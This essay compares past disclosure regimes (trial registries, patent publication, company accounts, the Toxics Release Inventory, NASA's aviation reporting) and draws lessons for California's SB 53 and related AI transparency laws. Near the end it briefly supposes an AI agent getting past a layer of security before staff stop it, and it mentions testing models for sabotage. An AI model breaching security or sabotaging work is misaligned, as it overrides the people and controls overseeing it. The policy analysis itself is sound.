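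In 1997 Congress passed a law creating ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register for trials of treatments for serious diseases. The register opened in 2000. Researchers enter a trial's design and main outcome, ideally before the trial begins, so that anyone can later check whether they reported the outcome they had named. Leading medical journals soon made registration a condition of publication.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compares 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

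| | Published before 2000 | Published from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| Same, counting only trials whose main outcome included deaths or illness | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| Compared the treatment with a placebo | 18 (60%) | 16 (64%) |

The success rate dropped just as sharply among trials that measured deaths or illness, so the shift away from indirect main outcomes, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, doesn't explain the fall. Just over half of the earlier trials had an indirect main outcome, compared with four of the later ones.

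Of the explanations Kaplan and Irvin examined, registration was the most strongly associated with the fall, but they warned that their design could not establish a cause. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome, so those trials might have reported a success if the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

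They thought several other explanations were unlikely. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones. Drug companies sponsored or supplied 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made favourable results more likely. Earlier researchers had already studied nearly all the treatments, so the institute had not turned to less promising drugs. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for new treatments to help, and the institute had become much more involved in running the trials.

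Eighteen of the 25 registered trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list began before 2000, when the register did not yet exist. The design of ALLHAT, a study of blood pressure and cholesterol drugs that accounts for three of the 25, was published in 1996. Registration can't have changed the original design of these 18 trials, though it may have stopped some researchers from promoting a more flattering result.

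Very large trials also tend to have low success rates. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports a significant benefit on the main outcome in only 33 of 120 such trials (28%). Registration probably made published claims more reliable, but it is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 57% to 8%.

### Publishing patent applications sooner

An inventor who obtains a patent has to publish how the invention works, and in return can stop others from using it for a limited time. Before 2000, the US patent office kept applications secret until it granted the patent. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required it to publish most of them 18 months after filing. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had warned that the legislation would badly hurt small inventors and discourage new inventions. Congress passed it anyway, but let inventors opt out of publication if they were not seeking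 a patent abroad.

*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions, which the act did not affect. The act brought publication in the United States forward by about a year and a half. Afterwards, inventors cited the American patents sooner and more often. New patents overlapped more with distantly related ones and less with nearly identical ones, and applicants abandoned fewer applications.

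One would expect this if inventors learned about each other's work in time to build on it instead of repeating it. Suppose a company applies to patent a battery coating and receives the patent after 36 months. A rival plans to start the same project 20 months after the application. Under the old rule, the rival could work for 16 months before learning it was too late, whereas under the new rule it could read the application two months before starting.

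Early publication discloses the most where the patent office is slow. Hegde and colleagues found that companies whose delays were one standard deviation longer (a measure of how much delays typically varied) increased their research spending by 4% after the act. This is evidence against the laureates' warning, at least for research as a whole.

A weakness of the study is that European offices had already been publishing applications on the twin inventions, so some of the extra American citations may show only that inventors and patent examiners could find the documents more easily. The changes in overlap and abandoned applications are more persuasive than the citations.

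Readers of patent applications are often inventors, who can use a technical description directly. The first inventor can also disclose a technique without giving up the chance of a legal monopoly on it. SB 53 neither requires developers to publish their techniques nor protects those that do, so it should spread much less technical knowledge than patent law does. Testing is the most likely exception, because a company that describes a good test for sabotage in its system card may save a rival from inventing one.

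### Publishing company accounts

European law requires limited-liability companies to publish their accounts, but lets each country exempt smaller ones from most of the detail. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) used the differences between countries' size thresholds to study how this duty affects innovation.

For each industry, the researchers built one Europe-wide distribution of company sizes and calculated what share of it would have to report under each country's thresholds, so that national differences in company size would not distort the comparison. They could not compare large companies directly with small ones because the two differ in many other ways. Their data on innovation came mainly from confidential surveys in up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018, so a company's public accounts could not affect its answers.

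Requiring another 10% of the companies in an industry to report lowered the share that innovated by about 5% of its average level. If 40% of companies normally innovated, the share would fall to 38%. The average company also spent less on innovation, but the industry's total spending did not fall, because a few companies, mostly larger ones, spent more.

Both can be true in, for example, a hypothetical industry where nine small companies each spend €1 million on innovation and one large company spends €91 million. If the small ones halve their spending and the large one adds €4.5 million, the total stays at €100 million, but the average change across the ten companies is a cut of about 45%.

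Breuer and colleagues suggest that larger competitors could see from published accounts which small markets were profitable. Companies that had to report earned lower profit margins and developed fewer innovations of their own, although they imitated others as much as before. Reporting made it easier to raise money, but not by enough to offset the loss.

Germany provided a second test because it did not enforce the reporting duty until 2007. Breuer and colleagues compared local industries with many limited-liability companies, which had to comply, to those with few. Again fewer companies innovated, and this time total local spending on innovation fell too. The fall came largely from niche markets with only one or two companies, most of them small.

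These findings give some support to critics who say disclosure can hold research back, but they may not show that small companies always suffer more. The largest European companies had to report under every country's rules, so the study mainly measured what happened when smaller ones had to report too.

SB 53 places its main duties on the largest developers and does not make them reveal which products are profitable. Rivals can also learn a lot about a released model by using it. The European evidence is more relevant to California's proposed SB 27, because monthly reports on computing power could show competitors how much a company invests in research.

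### The Toxics Release Inventory

After a leak from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984, the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986. A factory covered by the law must report each year how many pounds of a listed chemical it releases, but only if it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of the chemical or otherwise uses more than 10,000. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures, but the reporting duty does not require factories to release less.

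The programme soon looked like a great success. Brett notes in *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* (2024) that the EPA reported a 44% fall in releases, and that each filing cost a company only about $1,100. Investors also seemed to react. James Hamilton found in 1995 that share prices fell when companies disclosed their releases, and Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that companies whose share prices fell more later reported larger cuts in releases.

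But a factory can reduce its reported releases to zero by using slightly less of a chemical. Suppose it uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 2,000. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds and its releases fall in proportion, it still releases about 1,890 pounds but no longer has to report them.

In *What do we really know?*, Bennear (2008) estimated how much this mattered in Massachusetts. An early version appears in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004). Massachusetts factories must also report how much of each chemical they use, and the state asks those that stop reporting a chemical to explain why. Between 1990 and 1999, factories stopped reporting a chemical 3,758 times and explained why in 1,271 cases. In 844 of those cases (66%), they were still using the chemical in amounts below the threshold.

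Bennear used these answers to predict the reason in most of the other cases. For a worst-case estimate, Bennear assumed that factories below the threshold kept releasing each chemical at the last rate they had reported. On that assumption, the thresholds accounted for up to 40% of the reported fall in releases in Massachusetts. They could also distort comparisons between factories. When Bennear ranked factories by their releases and divided them into quarters, up to 45% of the placings could be wrong.

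If the worst case for Massachusetts held across the country, a reported fall of 44% would mean a real fall of about 26% (44 × 0.6). That would still be a considerable improvement, but disclosure may not have caused it. Massachusetts, for example, also required factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals.

Other problems with the data are harder to measure. Factories often estimate their releases, and some sent their waste elsewhere instead of producing less. The totals also count a pound of a mild chemical the same as a pound of a very poisonous one. Brett concludes from later studies that the inventory had no durable effect on companies' environmental performance. Bennear's figures don't support a claim that strong, since even in the worst case 60% of the Massachusetts decline was not due to the thresholds.

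Local pressure may have helped reduce releases. In the same EPA volume, Michael Kraft, Troy Abel and Mark Stephan analysed reports from 11,353 factories. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had a higher ratio of factories that cut releases to factories that increased them. The comparison allowed for some differences in state policy, but it covered only 40 states and can't establish that the groups caused the cuts.

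Those groups also did much of the work of making the data usable. The Environmental Defense Fund turned the data into local scorecards, and other campaigners ranked the biggest polluters. Brett reports that most of the groups have since stopped. If a disclosure law relies on volunteers, its effect may therefore weaken as their funding or interest runs out.

Factories could also learn from their own reports. Brett notes that some factories had never collected figures on all these chemicals in one place, and that the best-known improvements came soon after the law passed. A manager who learns how much solvent is escaping has a reason to stop the waste, even if nobody outside the factory reads the report.

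Two other environmental laws seem to have worked better. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to send customers an annual report on water quality. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead found that larger suppliers in Massachusetts, which had to mail the report to every customer, reduced their violations of drinking water standards by 30% to 44%. The suppliers already had legal limits to meet, and the reports showed customers when a supplier had failed to meet them.

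California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. Most shoppers ignore the warnings, but many companies changed their products to avoid giving them. Private groups can sue businesses that fail to warn, and Brett thinks this legal threat did more than consumer pressure to bring about these changes. A company could also avoid the duty to warn by removing the chemical.

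### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had a reliable way to warn those at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Many pilots did not want to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

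People report partly because it protects them. If they file within ten days of an unintentional violation, the FAA will normally not fine them or suspend their licence. This doesn't apply to accidents or crimes, or to people who have broken the rules in the previous five years. NASA's analysts can telephone the reporter for more details, then detach the part of the report with the reporter's name and return it as proof of filing. Pilots also benefit from the system because another crew's warning might save their lives.

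The reports have given researchers new subjects to study. In 1981 the NASA scientists Charles Billings and E. S. Cheaney published an analysis of about 28,000 of them. More than 70% involved problems in passing information between people, such as a misheard instruction. Accident investigators would have needed a very long time to find this pattern, because few such mistakes end in a crash.

However, researchers cannot use the data to tell how common a problem is. Suppose pilots at an airport have 40 near misses in one year and report half of them, making 20 reports. The next year they have 30 near misses but, after a safety campaign, report 80% of them, making 24 reports. Reports have risen by a fifth even though near misses have fallen by a quarter. NASA therefore warns against treating the number of reports as a rate, although at least that many events occurred.

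The number of accidents the system has prevented is also hard to measure. Flying has become much safer since the 1974 crash, but airlines changed their equipment, training and procedures over the same decades. After the crash, for example, the FAA required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

### The California working group's historical cases

Bommasani and colleagues based their recommendations partly on the history of tobacco, oil and the internet. In 1954 tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about the dangers of smoking, while private research they had funded confirmed those dangers. The first federal warning label, in 1966, was one mild sentence that the companies had preferred to stronger wording. Lawsuits later exposed their conduct and led to a 1998 settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion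 to $240 billion in its first 25 years.

The oil industry's history was similar. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice. ExxonMobil's scientists later forecast global warming fairly accurately, but the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. The working group inferred that AI developers should have to disclose what they know about risks, and that independent experts should check what they disclose.

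Both cases support the idea that companies may hide serious dangers they know about. They are weaker evidence that a disclosure duty would have changed what the companies did, because neither industry had to publish its internal research at the time. The working group also chose industries with notorious records of deception, so the cases are not evidence of how often companies do this.

The internet case suggests that information alone is often not enough to bring about safer design. Researchers had been publishing warnings about computer security since at least the 1970s. In 1988 a student released a self-copying program, the Morris worm, to count the machines on the internet. He lost control of it, and it infected 5% to 10% of those machines within a day. Policymakers had known about the weaknesses but had dealt with individual incidents instead of requiring a safer design.

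Most of the working group's examples of successful regulation were rules on products, such as pesticide approvals, building codes and the 1968 requirement that new cars have seat belts, which federal officials credit with saving more than 8,900 lives a year. These examples support the group's claim that industries can thrive under safety regulation, but they would be better evidence for a law like SB 1047, which set requirements for models themselves, than for SB 53.

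Taken together, the cases fit the group's view that transparency needs independent verification, which SB 53 mostly lacks.

### When disclosure changes the work

The earlier laws had the most effect where they required information in a standard form, readers could compare it, someone could act on it, and people could report safely. The table compares the AI laws in force in December 2026 against these conditions.

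| Condition | Earlier example | AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Standard format | Every registered trial must name its main outcome | SB 53 lists ten topics, but developers decide what to write about them |
| Comparable numbers | Water suppliers report violations of the same legal limits | Neither California nor the EU prescribes a common set of tests |
| Readers who can act | Journal editors can refuse an unregistered trial | California's Attorney General can sue, and the European Commission can fine developers |
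| Protection for those who report | Pilots avoid most penalties for honest mistakes | Some staff have protection, but companies that report incidents get no immunity |

A frontier AI framework resembles a trial registration in that a developer can name a test in advance and say what it will do if the model fails. But ClinicalTrials.gov keeps dated copies of earlier entries, so readers can see when researchers changed a trial's main outcome. SB 53 does not expressly require developers to keep old frameworks online, and Zhu found that companies left many changes out of their announcements. A public archive of every version would be an easy improvement.

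Common numbers would help only if they measured the right thing. Pounds of chemicals were easy to compare but were a poor measure of danger, and a simple count of AI incidents could be just as misleading. The definition of a critical safety incident also affects what developers must report, much as the threshold does for companies in the Toxics Release Inventory. If California reported three incidents one year and none the next, developers might have become safer, or their lawyers might have started reading the definition more narrowly. California could copy Massachusetts and ask for information about cases just below the threshold.

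The AI laws are strongest in giving someone the power to act. A developer that breaks a promise in its framework risks a lawsuit, whereas the Toxics Release Inventory relied on embarrassment once a factory had reported accurately. The laws are weaker on companies' internal use of their models, because only officials see the companies' summaries of the risks. Confidential reports can still be useful, since NASA keeps pilots' names secret and still warns other crews. But NASA has analysts who know aviation well, and a duty to publish anonymous incident totals once a year is a poor substitute for a prompt warning.

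Giving developers the kind of protection pilots have would be difficult. Thousands of pilots could have written a given report, but SB 53's main duties cover only a handful of companies, so removing a developer's name might not do much to hide its identity. Immunity could also weaken the law's main strength, because a company might escape punishment for breaking its framework by reporting the breach.

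Aviation avoids much of this conflict with separate reporting systems. Airlines must report accidents and certain serious incidents to federal investigators, while pilots can voluntarily report lesser mistakes to NASA. SB 53 lets both developers and the public report critical safety incidents, much as the working group recommended. But it has no separate channel for near misses, such as an agent that gets past one layer of security before staff stop it. A developer can keep such an event private, so its rivals may not learn about the weakness until their own agents find it.
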